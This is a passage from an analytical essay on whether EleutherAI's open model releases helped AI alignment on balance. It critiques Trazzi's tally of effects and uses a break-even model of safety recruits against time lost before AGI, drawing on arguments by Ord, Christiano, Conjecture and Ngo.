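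Much of the spending on chips came from closed-model companies competing with each other, and it would probably have continued if DeepSeek had kept R1 private. ChatGPT, a closed product, had set off the rush of investment more than two years earlier. Showing that an open release added to that rush would require evidence that a company or investor changed a spending plan because of the release. The closest evidence for R1 is Altman's promise to bring some releases forward, but that promise was about when OpenAI would publish its models, rather than how much it would spend on building them.

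## Weighing new researchers against lost time

Judging whether EleutherAI helped alignment overall requires comparing the researchers it attracted with the months lost to faster AI progress. Trazzi tried this in his 2022 comment on the Leahy interview, using the harm of publishing the GPT-3 paper as his unit of measurement. A second method converts recruits and lost time into years of research. Both methods depend on numbers that nobody has measured.

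### Trazzi's tally

Trazzi set the harm of publishing the GPT-3 paper at −1, so an effect scored −0.5 is half as harmful and one scored +1 would cancel out the paper's harm. He listed eight effects of EleutherAI and gave each a range that he thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| Effect | 80% interval | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Making machine-learning researchers more interested in scaling | −0.1 to −0.025 | −0.06 |
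| Harm from models EleutherAI might release later | −1 to −0.1 | −0.55 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 to 0.2 | −0.10 |
| Making machine-learning researchers more interested in alignment | 0.2 to 1 | 0.60 |
| Four of the five core people moving into alignment | 0.25 to 1 | 0.63 |
| Making alignment researchers more interested in prosaic alignment | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Creating a space where alignment has high status | 0.35 to 0.8 | 0.58 |
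| Total | −1 to 3.275 | 1.14 |

He added the lower ends to get −1 and the upper ends to get 3.275, though he acknowledged that probability doesn't work this way. The total falls to −1 only if all eight effects are at the bottom of their ranges. If the errors are independent, some guesses will be too high and others too low, so they will partly cancel out.

For independent and roughly normal errors, the right way to combine the intervals is to square half the width of each, add the squares and take the square root:

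√(0.15² + 0.0375² + 0.45² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.375² + 0.2² + 0.225²) ≈ 0.84

The 80% interval is then 1.14 ± 0.84, or about 0.3 to 2.0. This correction makes EleutherAI look better, because the whole interval is now above zero. But the errors probably aren't independent. One person chose all eight ranges, and if he was too generous about one benefit, he was probably too generous about others. A realistic interval would be wider than 0.3 to 2.0 and narrower than Trazzi's.

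A bigger problem is that Trazzi counted some benefits more than once. A space where newcomers hear about alignment is useful mainly because some of them become interested in it or change jobs, and he listed both separately. Interest in alignment is useful mainly if it leads someone to work on alignment. Without the entries for the space and for machine-learning researchers' interest in alignment, the midpoint drops from 1.14 to −0.04.

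Removing both entries takes out slightly too much, since the professors Leahy mentioned were not among the five core people. Removing only one leaves a midpoint of about 0.55. Other entries need changing too. The largest harm on the list comes from models that EleutherAI had not yet released. It later released models such as Pythia, which were built for research and far from the frontier, so the mild end of that range, −0.1, now looks more realistic than the midpoint. Using it adds 0.45 to the total. But Trazzi misquoted Leahy's figure about the core team, and halving that entry subtracts 0.31. Without the double counting, either change is large enough to determine whether the total is positive or negative.

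The unit is also hard to interpret. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months. If the paper brought AGI forward by the same amount, the midpoints of Trazzi's four benefits (2.1 in total) would be worth more than a year of extra time, which seems a lot for one chat server.

### How many recruits make up for a lost month?

A simple break-even model makes the comparison easier to check. It is only an illustration, not a published estimate. Suppose that N people work on alignment and AGI is T years away. They will do N·T researcher-years of work before it arrives. Now suppose that an open release brings AGI forward by d years and also brings in x counterfactual recruits, each as productive as the average researcher. The total becomes (N + x)(T − d). The two totals are equal when:

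x = N·d / (T − d)

If N is 600, roughly the number of technical safety researchers in 2025, losing a month means losing 50 researcher-years. Five recruits can make that up if they have ten years to work, but it takes about 26 if AGI is only two years away.

| Time lost | Recruits needed, AGI in 10 years | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 month | 5 | 10 | 26 |
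| 6 months | 32 | 67 | 200 |

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B together probably shortened the time to AGI by a few weeks at most. The field was about half as large in 2022, so two or three recruits would have been enough to make up for a lost month if AGI was ten years away. Leahy's four core members would have been enough if they all moved into alignment because of EleutherAI, though at least some of them might have done so anyway.

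By the same formula, Trazzi's estimate of the benefits is generous. A field of 300 researchers with ten years left would need about 35 more average researchers to make up for losing slightly more than a year.

*Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022) proposed the opposite trade, in which about half of alignment researchers would try to delay AI instead of doing research. One reader summarized the argument with a comparison much like the break-even model. A researcher with n years left adds n researcher-years by doing research. If she instead delays AI by m years, all p researchers in the field get that extra time, so delay is better when m·p is greater than n. In a field of 300, ten years of one person's research adds as much research time as a delay of about 12 days.

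Another reader doubted that delay would be so easy. He guessed that 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on capabilities, and thought that the more people wanted to build AI, the harder it would be to slow down. This is a good objection to campaigning for a slowdown, but a weaker one to withholding an open model, since a developer can do that without persuading anyone.

### Growth and training

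If the field keeps growing at its recent rate of 21% a year, 600 technical researchers would become about 4,000 in ten years. Losing the last month before AGI would then lose more than 330 researcher-years, compared with 50 without growth, and making up for it would take about 34 recruits. If AGI is two years away, growth raises the number of recruits needed only from 26 to 38. Growth therefore removes most of the advantage that a distant AGI gives to recruitment, unless the recruits bring in other people. If the recruited group also grows by 21% a year, about 11 initial recruits are enough over ten years.

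The philosopher Toby Ord gave a reason to expect this in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He thought an hour spent building a movement early could easily produce a hundred hours of work later. He also warned that fast growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. EleutherAI may have had a mild form of this problem, because it attracted many people who were more interested in models than in safety.

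Newcomers also need training. If each recruit needs r years before doing useful research, the break-even number becomes:

x = N·d / (T − d − r)

With one year of training, making up for a lost month takes about six recruits if AGI is ten years away and about 55 if it is two years away. With three years of training, it takes about seven recruits if AGI is ten years away, but no number is enough if AGI is two years away, because none would finish training in time.

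*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a rough research note, similarly recommends that researchers who can start immediately concentrate on scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated very soon, such as in 2027. It argues that funders have more to gain from scenarios around 2035, because there is time to start organisations and train people. Beginners also need time to train, so an open release that mainly attracts them is a poor bet for anyone who expects AGI within a couple of years.

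The recruits may also be less useful than the average researcher. In the comments on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a reader criticised dividing the field's total impact equally among its members. He thought 500 researchers would be much more than half as likely to avert a disaster as 1,000 would. He suggested assuming that risk falls by a fixed percentage each time the total work doubles.

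That assumption alone doesn't change the break-even number, because a year of a recruit's work still counts the same as a year of anyone else's. But adding people, unlike adding time, can lead to duplicated work. Suppose that four times as many people, working over the same period, achieve only twice as much. The number of recruits needed to make up for a lost month then roughly doubles, to ten if ten years are left and 53 if two are left.

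### Recruits who go into capabilities

A release can also draw people into capabilities research, which makes d larger. Over ten years, one average safety recruit adds ten researcher-years, about as much work as 600 researchers do in six days. If newcomers divide as the 2026 conference papers do, about eleven go into other AI research for each one who goes into safety. The group of twelve then does more harm than good if the eleven together bring AGI forward by more than six days, or about half a day each. If AGI is two years away, the limit is less than three hours each.

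An average newcomer probably stays below that limit. If 30,000 people work on capabilities research, which is a guess, and one more person speeds it up by one part in 30,000, AGI that was ten years away would arrive about three hours sooner. But someone who joins the small team training a frontier model, as Ben Wang may have done at OpenAI, could easily bring AGI forward by more than half a day. The result therefore depends heavily on what a few very able people do, which the number of newcomers doesn't measure.

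In *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, Gooen and Shovelain applied a similar test to individual research projects. "FAI" stands for friendly AI, an older name for AI that is safe and beneficial. Their model uses two ratios to set a limit on how much knowledge about building general AI a project can produce for each unit of knowledge about making it friendly. A project that exceeds the limit is harmful even if its safety results are good.

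A more permissive model assumes that things go well if the world's safety work is more than some fixed fraction of its capabilities work. A project then helps if it has a higher proportion of safety work than the rest of the world. If only 3% of AI research is about safety, a project split equally between safety and capabilities easily meets this standard, and EleutherAI probably would too. But the model assumes that enough safety researchers can always catch up. One critic replied that capabilities researchers might finish first even if safety researchers outnumbered them 100 to 1.

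### Research that takes time whoever does it

Adding people doesn't speed up some kinds of work. One alignment researcher gave a hypothetical example in which alignment requires 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in projects lasting five years each. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, a release that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to solve any of those four problems, even if the release attracts enough people to finish everything else.

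He expected theoretical work to be the slow part, because researchers may have to replace a whole set of ideas before they can understand the problem. Observing how current models behave is easier to divide among many people, and EleutherAI's recruits mostly did this kind of experimental work. Readers who agree with Millidge that experiments will solve alignment can therefore accept the break-even model as a rough guide, but those who think theory is the obstacle have good reason to reject it.

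Ord also listed this effect, which he called serial depth, as a reason to start work early, but he was less sure of it than of his other reasons. The business examples he knew of suggested that projects need a head start of a couple of years at most. If alignment is similar, losing a month matters much less than in the example with 25-year problems. Nobody knows which case is closer to alignment, because nobody has solved it yet.

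### Does it matter when the time is lost?

The break-even model gives every month equal weight, but a month of research with today's AI models may be worth less than a month with much stronger ones. Ord thought that research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much when done decades ahead as when done later. Researchers working early may choose the wrong problem, or solve one that better tools would have made easy.

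Christiano quantified his overhang argument in a reply to Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which argued that a small early speedup can bring a lethal AGI significantly closer. He guessed that making AI look a year more advanced would bring AGI forward by only about half a year, because later progress would be slower. If later years are worth twice as much as present ones, the half-year regained later would fully make up for the year lost now.

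This doesn't justify EleutherAI's releases, at least by Christiano's own judgement, because he thought faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, before EleutherAI released anything. Conjecture's side put the change slightly earlier, at GPT-2. There is also weak evidence against the idea that slower progress later makes up for faster progress now. A researcher who had looked at past advances in AI and other technologies said large jumps did not seem to lead to slower progress afterwards, though he called the work very preliminary and had done no careful statistics.

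Conjecture's claim about early pushes also needs a qualification, because an early push is worse than a later one only if it keeps progress faster afterwards. If AI ability doubles every year, a single 10% improvement brings every later level forward by about 50 days, whether it comes now or five years from now. But raising the speed of progress by 1% brings AGI forward by about five weeks if it was ten years away, and by only one week if it was two years away. A release could speed up progress in this lasting way if it permanently attracted more investment, but not if it merely saved somebody a few weeks of programming.

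Late months may be even more valuable if AI systems do much of the safety research themselves. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* points out that once an AI can do a job, an employer can run as many copies as it can pay for. If AI systems were doing the work of 6,000 safety researchers alongside 600 people, losing a month would mean losing 550 researcher-years, as much as 55 people could do in ten years. But a release that brings everything forward equally, including those AI researchers, doesn't shorten that final period. The lost month comes from an earlier stage, when fewer people are working and they have weaker models to study.

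### Ngo's objection to these calculations

Ngo distrusts this kind of reasoning altogether. In *What just happened?*, he argues that there are so many possible futures that people can nearly always find one in which their preferred project helps. Money, prestige or a strong wish to have an impact can determine which one they choose. He compares them to an investor who says the stock market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. Other people are making similar plans, and together they make the bubble bigger.

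Trazzi's tally is open to this criticism, even though he was candid. He had just spent three hours talking to Leahy, and hours more talking to someone who worked on GPT-J. He said the conversations helped him understand their perspective better, and he then chose every range himself. A critic of EleutherAI could use the same method to get a negative total without entering any obviously wrong numbers.

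Ngo prefers strategies that work well under many different assumptions, and wants people to act as if they were deciding for a much wider group than themselves. The break-even model shows why the second rule matters. Suppose twenty developers each make a release that brings AGI a month closer. If AGI is otherwise ten years away, each release needs six recruits to break even, instead of the five that a single release would need. If it is two years away, the releases together use up 20 of the remaining 24 months, and each needs 150 recruits instead of 26.

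Even without a calculation, a developer has to publish the weights or keep them private, and a funder has to accept or reject the application. Either choice involves a guess about recruits and lost time, and a guess is harder to criticise if nobody writes it down. Ngo also asks people to say which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it when events prove those beliefs wrong. EleutherAI could have done this before releasing GPT-J by writing down how many new alignment researchers it expected within three years, a forecast anyone could have checked by 2024.
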